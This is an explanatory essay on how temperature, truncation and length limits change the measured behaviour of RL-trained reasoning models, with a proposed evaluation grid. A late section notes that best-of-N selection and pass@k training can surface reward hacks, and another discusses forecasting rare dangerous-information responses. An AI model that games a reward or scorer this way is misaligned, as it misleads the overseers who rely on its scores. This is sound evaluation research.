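In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models of 1.5B and 7B parameters on three maths benchmarks. They varied temperature from 0 to 1 with top-p fixed at 0.9, then top-p from 0 to 1 with temperature fixed at 0.8.

| What changed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Temperature | Up to 15% |
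| Top-p | Up to 8% |
| Computing cluster, with the same settings | Up to 8% on AIME 2024 |
| Random seed for a single run of the test | Standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, worst on the smallest benchmarks |

Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable scores. Higher values of top-p generally raised accuracy without making the scores less stable.

The largest temperature effects probably include some noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten seeds per setting on the two small benchmarks. If single runs have a standard deviation of five points, the highest and lowest averages across eleven temperatures would differ by about five points even if temperature had no effect.

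Published results often mix the effects of test settings with those of training. Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed open reasoning models and found that the original evaluations used temperatures from 0 to 0.7, length limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and between one and 64 attempts per problem. The OpenRS project had reported gains of 10–15% from reinforcement learning on a 1.5B model. With the same test procedure for every model, its first model scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the starting model. Of the models trained with reinforcement learning from that starting point, only DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0% on AIME 2024, showed robust gains across benchmarks.

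Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature and top-p for each model, then keeping them fixed across tasks. That makes sense for comparing models at their best, but someone deciding whether to release a model needs the score at the settings people will use, which may be lower. The best score from eleven temperatures on a 30-problem exam is also partly luck, so evaluators should choose the temperature on separate problems.

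### Temperature sensitivity after reinforcement learning

Recent measurements conflict on whether a higher temperature helps. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) warns that low temperatures can trap a reasoning model in loops, and notes that providers usually suggest 0.6 to 1 partly for this reason. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect on Qwen3-32B after compressing its weights to two bits each.

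| | Greedy decoding | T = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.6% | 65.0% |
| Responses with loops | 28.8% | 18.0% |
| Responses that reach the limit | 26.2% | 13.2% |
| Average length (tokens) | 10,248 | 7,325 |

An 8B model compressed in the same way stayed at 16–17% accuracy with either temperature setting, so changing the temperature didn't restore the accuracy lost to compression. Two-bit compression is extreme, but models are often compressed less severely for everyday use, which is a reason to test the compressed model rather than the original.

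*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found a difference in the other direction. Llama 3.1 8B solved 66.7% of 60 maths problems with greedy decoding and 60.0% at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p 0.95, where its responses were about 20% longer. The gap is only four problems, so it may be due to chance.

The effect of test temperature also depends on the task. Before reinforcement learning, the AceReason model of Liu and colleagues scored three points lower on AIME 2025 when they raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, but only 0.3 points lower on LiveCodeBench v5.

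Reinforcement learning may make a model less sensitive to temperature. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, a small model's accuracy hardly depended on temperature after GRPO, and Polaris's temperature zones moved up during training. Sharper logits would explain both results, since the same temperature would then add less randomness. In line with this, An and colleagues advise running their finished models at a higher temperature than Qwen3.

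Changing the sampling temperature at test time had a modest effect on one model already trained with reinforcement learning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested its Qwen3-4B model on 120 AIME problems with top-p 0.95. Pass@256 was 58.3% at a temperature of 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8.

Changing the decoding method made more difference than adjusting the temperature. The same study sampled from the original model wherever the two models agreed and took the trained model's top token wherever they disagreed. This raised pass@256 to 67.5%, so adjusting the temperature had not recovered all the available variety.

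Some trained models are sensitive to temperature, however. In *A2SEARCH*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested three 7B search agents, all trained with reinforcement learning, at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. As the temperature rose, Search-R1 found slightly more of the correct answers, and its F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, stayed nearly constant. AFM-MHQA declined sharply on both measures.

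Zhang and colleagues didn't test the agents before reinforcement learning, so AFM-MHQA may have been even more sensitive before it. Comparisons of newer models before and after training still seem to be missing. A team can do one with little compute by running both checkpoints at three or four temperatures.

For some of the newest models, temperature is no longer the main setting to test. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that temperature is de-emphasized in models such as the GPT-5 series, and it sets their reasoning parameters instead. For models where it still sets the temperature, it uses 0.6 for writing proofs and 0.01 for checking them. A model that will do both should be tested at both temperatures.

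### Responses longer than those in training

Users may run a model with a lower output limit than it had in training. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower limits reduced accuracy, especially on problems that need long solutions, and that the size of the drop varied between models and benchmarks. A team that plans to serve a model with an 8K-token limit should therefore not rely on a score measured at 32K.

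Allowing longer responses in testing than in training can raise scores. In the AceReason tests described earlier, the model trained without masking at a 32K limit scored 0.7 to 1.6 points higher when tested at 64K than at 32K. The gains are modest because only responses that would have run past 32K can benefit.

The base model supported only 4,096 tokens. Before reinforcement learning, the AceReason team changed its position encoding, which represents each token's place in the text, to support 128K. A test at 64K was therefore well within the range the encoding supported.

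Polaris shows that a model trained without such a margin can do poorly on long responses. Its 4B model came from Qwen3-4B, which was pretrained with a context length of 32K tokens. An and colleagues raised the response limit to 52K during reinforcement learning, but fewer than 10% of rollouts reached it, so the model got little practice at that length. When they sampled 1,920 responses to 60 AIME problems, only 26% of those longer than 32K tokens were correct.

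Hard problems tend to produce long responses, so that low figure reflects difficulty as well as length. But An and colleagues recovered part of the loss without retraining. Qwen3 encodes a token's position by rotating parts of its internal vectors, and positions beyond 32K tokens produce angles that pretraining didn't cover. They used YaRN, a method that slows these rotations so that the angles in longer text stay closer to the range covered in pretraining. With a scaling factor of 1.5, which stretches 32K to 48K, accuracy on the long responses rose to over 50%.

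The 26% and 50% figures are hard to compare directly because the responses longer than 32K may come from different problems with and without YaRN. Accuracy on the whole test is better evidence. With YaRN, it kept rising as the limit grew towards 96K, but without it, accuracy levelled off after 64K.

YaRN also has a setting that adjusts the model's attention. An and colleagues switched it off because it harmed long reasoning, although it helps models retrieve facts from long documents. A team that extends a model's context length therefore has to test the extended model on the intended task. It should also retest short prompts, which the rescaling may affect too.

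### Overconfidence after entropy collapse

A deployed system may use the model's own probabilities to pick the best of several responses or to send doubtful answers to a person. This works only if correct answers tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that entropy collapse is associated with a weaker link between probability and correctness.

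They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using exact sampling and a limit of 4,096 tokens. They then compared the average log-probability per token of correct and wrong responses. Before training, correct responses generally had higher values. After training, both groups had higher values and the gap was smaller. The model was therefore more confident in its wrong answers, and its confidence was less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

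Four runs used different weights for an entropy term in the objective. A negative weight pushes entropy down and a positive one pushes it up.

| Weight of the entropy term | Entropy collapse | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | Most severe | Worst |
| 0 (ordinary GRPO) | Second | Second |
| +0.001 | Third | Third |
| +0.002 | Least severe | Mildest |

The matching order suggests a connection, but four runs of one model can't show that low entropy causes the miscalibration. Some of the narrowing also comes from the measure itself, because a log-probability can't exceed zero, so the gap has to shrink as both groups approach zero. A better test is how often a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, since this depends only on how the responses rank.

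Higher accuracy doesn't seem to require overconfidence. In another run, Jin and colleagues adjusted the entropy term during training to hold entropy near its starting level of 0.37 nats. That model ended with higher accuracy on AIME 2024 than the model trained with ordinary GRPO, whose entropy collapsed.

Temperature can also make confidence scores misleading. In the three-token example, the top token has a probability of 0.67 at a temperature of 1 and 0.82 at 0.6. If the software reports probabilities after applying the temperature, a confidence threshold chosen at a temperature of 1 will accept more doubtful answers at 0.6. Rescaling can correct confidence that is too high on average, but it can't do much if correct and wrong answers get nearly the same values.

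### Rare behaviours over many uses

A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses has a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000. In a million uses, it will appear about ten times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work with each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to that prompt shows the behaviour. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one response, the chance of at least one occurrence is

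1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The average rate doesn't show how the risk is spread across prompts. A rate of one in 100,000 could mean that every prompt has that chance of triggering the behaviour, or that one prompt in 10,000 triggers it 10% of the time and the rest never do. In the second case, anyone who finds such a prompt can easily reproduce the behaviour.

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst prompt in a large deployment from a much smaller test.

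1. Estimate p for every test prompt and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores. Fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to estimate the highest p among n prompts.

If the riskiest of 100 prompts has p = 0.0001 and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = 0.001, −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or 0.75 times its earlier value. Under the straight line, every further tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p by 0.75 again. The forecast p for the riskiest prompt is therefore 0.6% among 10,000 prompts and 2% among 100,000.

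The team tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the value for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

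The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains. It is more useful for deciding where to investigate further than for certifying that a behaviour will stay below some rate.

An elicitation probability applies only to the sampling settings under which it was measured. The coding shortcut above has a probability of 3%, 0.3% or zero, depending on the temperature and top-p. For most of their measurements, Jones and colleagues compute the model's probability for one specific harmful text, which takes a single pass through the model and no sampling.

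A team can sample at a temperature of 1 until a bad response turns up, then compute the probability of that response under the intended temperature and top-p. This probability is only a lower bound on how often the behaviour would occur under those settings, since the model can show it in many other words.

### Training for the intended decoding

Training with the sampling settings that users will have is the simplest way to close the gap between training and use. But a low temperature reduces exploration, and training doesn't change the behaviours that truncation blocks. Changing the training objective makes more sense when users will draw several responses and keep the best one.

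Ordinary reinforcement learning may help such users little. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared DeepScaleR with its starting model on AIME 2024 and found that training had raised pass@1 by 9.0 points, but pass@5 by only 0.6 and pass@10 by 0.2. A 7B model that had instead learned from written solutions gained 5.7 points on pass@1 and 13.5 on pass@10, though it had a different starting model.

A pass@k objective rewards the model for solving a prompt at least once in k attempts:

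J = average over prompts of 1 − (1 − q)^k

Here q is the success rate on a prompt under the temperature, truncation and length limit that users will run the model with. A small change in q changes the prompt's term in the objective by k(1 − q)^(k−1) times as much, so this factor is the weight that training gives to raising q on that prompt. In ordinary training, where k = 1, the factor is 1 whatever the value of q.

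| Success rate per response | Factor for k = 8 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | Less than 0.001 |

The objective shifts training toward hard prompts and almost stops training on prompts the model solves half the time, because at least one of eight attempts at such a prompt already succeeds 99.6% of the time. A user who draws only one response to such a prompt still gets a wrong answer half the time, so the objective suits only products that draw k responses and can check them.

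The trainer has to estimate the objective from a group of G rollouts. If c of them are correct, the share of all possible sets of k rollouts that contain a correct one is

1 − C(G − c, k) / C(G, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two correct rollouts out of 16 and k = 8, this gives 0.77. Putting the observed success rate of 2/16 into the first formula gives 0.66, and on average that shortcut comes out too low.

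In best-of-N sampling, a scoring model is used to select one of N responses. If the scores are always accurate and answers are either right or wrong, its success rate equals pass@N. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning raises the expected quality of the selected response instead of the average response. InfAlign extends the idea to other decoding procedures. It replaces each reward with the response's rank among the starting model's responses to the same prompt, then transforms the ranks to suit the procedure, e.g. by giving extra weight to the top ranks for best-of-N.

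Selecting responses with a flawed scorer is risky. If a model produces a reward hack in 0.1% of responses and the scorer always ranks it highest, best-of-64 returns the hack 6.2% of the time. Training with a pass@k objective can increase the risk, because it puts most of its weight on hard prompts, where few correct solutions compete with a hack. Before adopting either method, a team should test the scorer on the responses it selects, since a random sample would contain few hacks.

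### A test grid

Suppose a team trained a model with exact sampling and a 32K limit, and plans to recommend a temperature of 0.6 with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. The following grid covers the main differences.

| Purpose | Temperature | Truncation | Length limit | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | 0.6 | Top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | 32K | 64 per problem |
| Training settings | 1.0 | None | 32K | 64 per problem |
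| Effect of temperature alone | 0.6 | None | 32K | 64 per problem |
| Effect of truncation alone | 1.0 | Top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | 32K | 64 per problem |
| Loops and most likely behaviour | 0 | Not needed | 32K | 1 per problem |
| Highest temperature users can set | For example, 1.5 | None | 32K | 16 per problem |
| Less room | 0.6 | Top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | 8K | 16 per problem |
| More room | 0.6 | Top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | 64K | 16 per problem |
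| Rare behaviours | 0.6 and 1.0 | With and without | 32K | 1 for each of 3,000 prompts, then 100 for each of the riskiest |

The first four rows matter most because they separate the effect of temperature from that of truncation. The numbers of responses suit a 30-problem exam, and larger benchmarks need fewer per problem. On AIME 2024, Liu and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.8 points with 16 responses per problem, 1.2 with 32 and 0.7 with 64. A difference of about two points between two rows is therefore probably real with 64 responses per problem, but with 16 the difference needs to be about five points.

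For each row, the team should log accuracy, pass@k with k set to the number of samples users will draw, the share of responses that reach the limit, the share that contain loops, and how well the model's probabilities separate correct answers from wrong ones. It should run the grid on the weights it will serve, after any compression. If 3,000 prompts produce no case of a rare behaviour, the average rate on such prompts is probably below 0.1%. This estimate applies only to the settings in that row.

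If a harmful behaviour appears with the training settings but not with the settings planned for deployment, the right response depends on who controls the sampler. A company that serves the model itself can keep the temperature and truncation fixed, and repeat the test whenever it changes them. A team that publishes the weights can't enforce its recommended settings, so it has to train the behaviour away, using sampling settings that still produce it.
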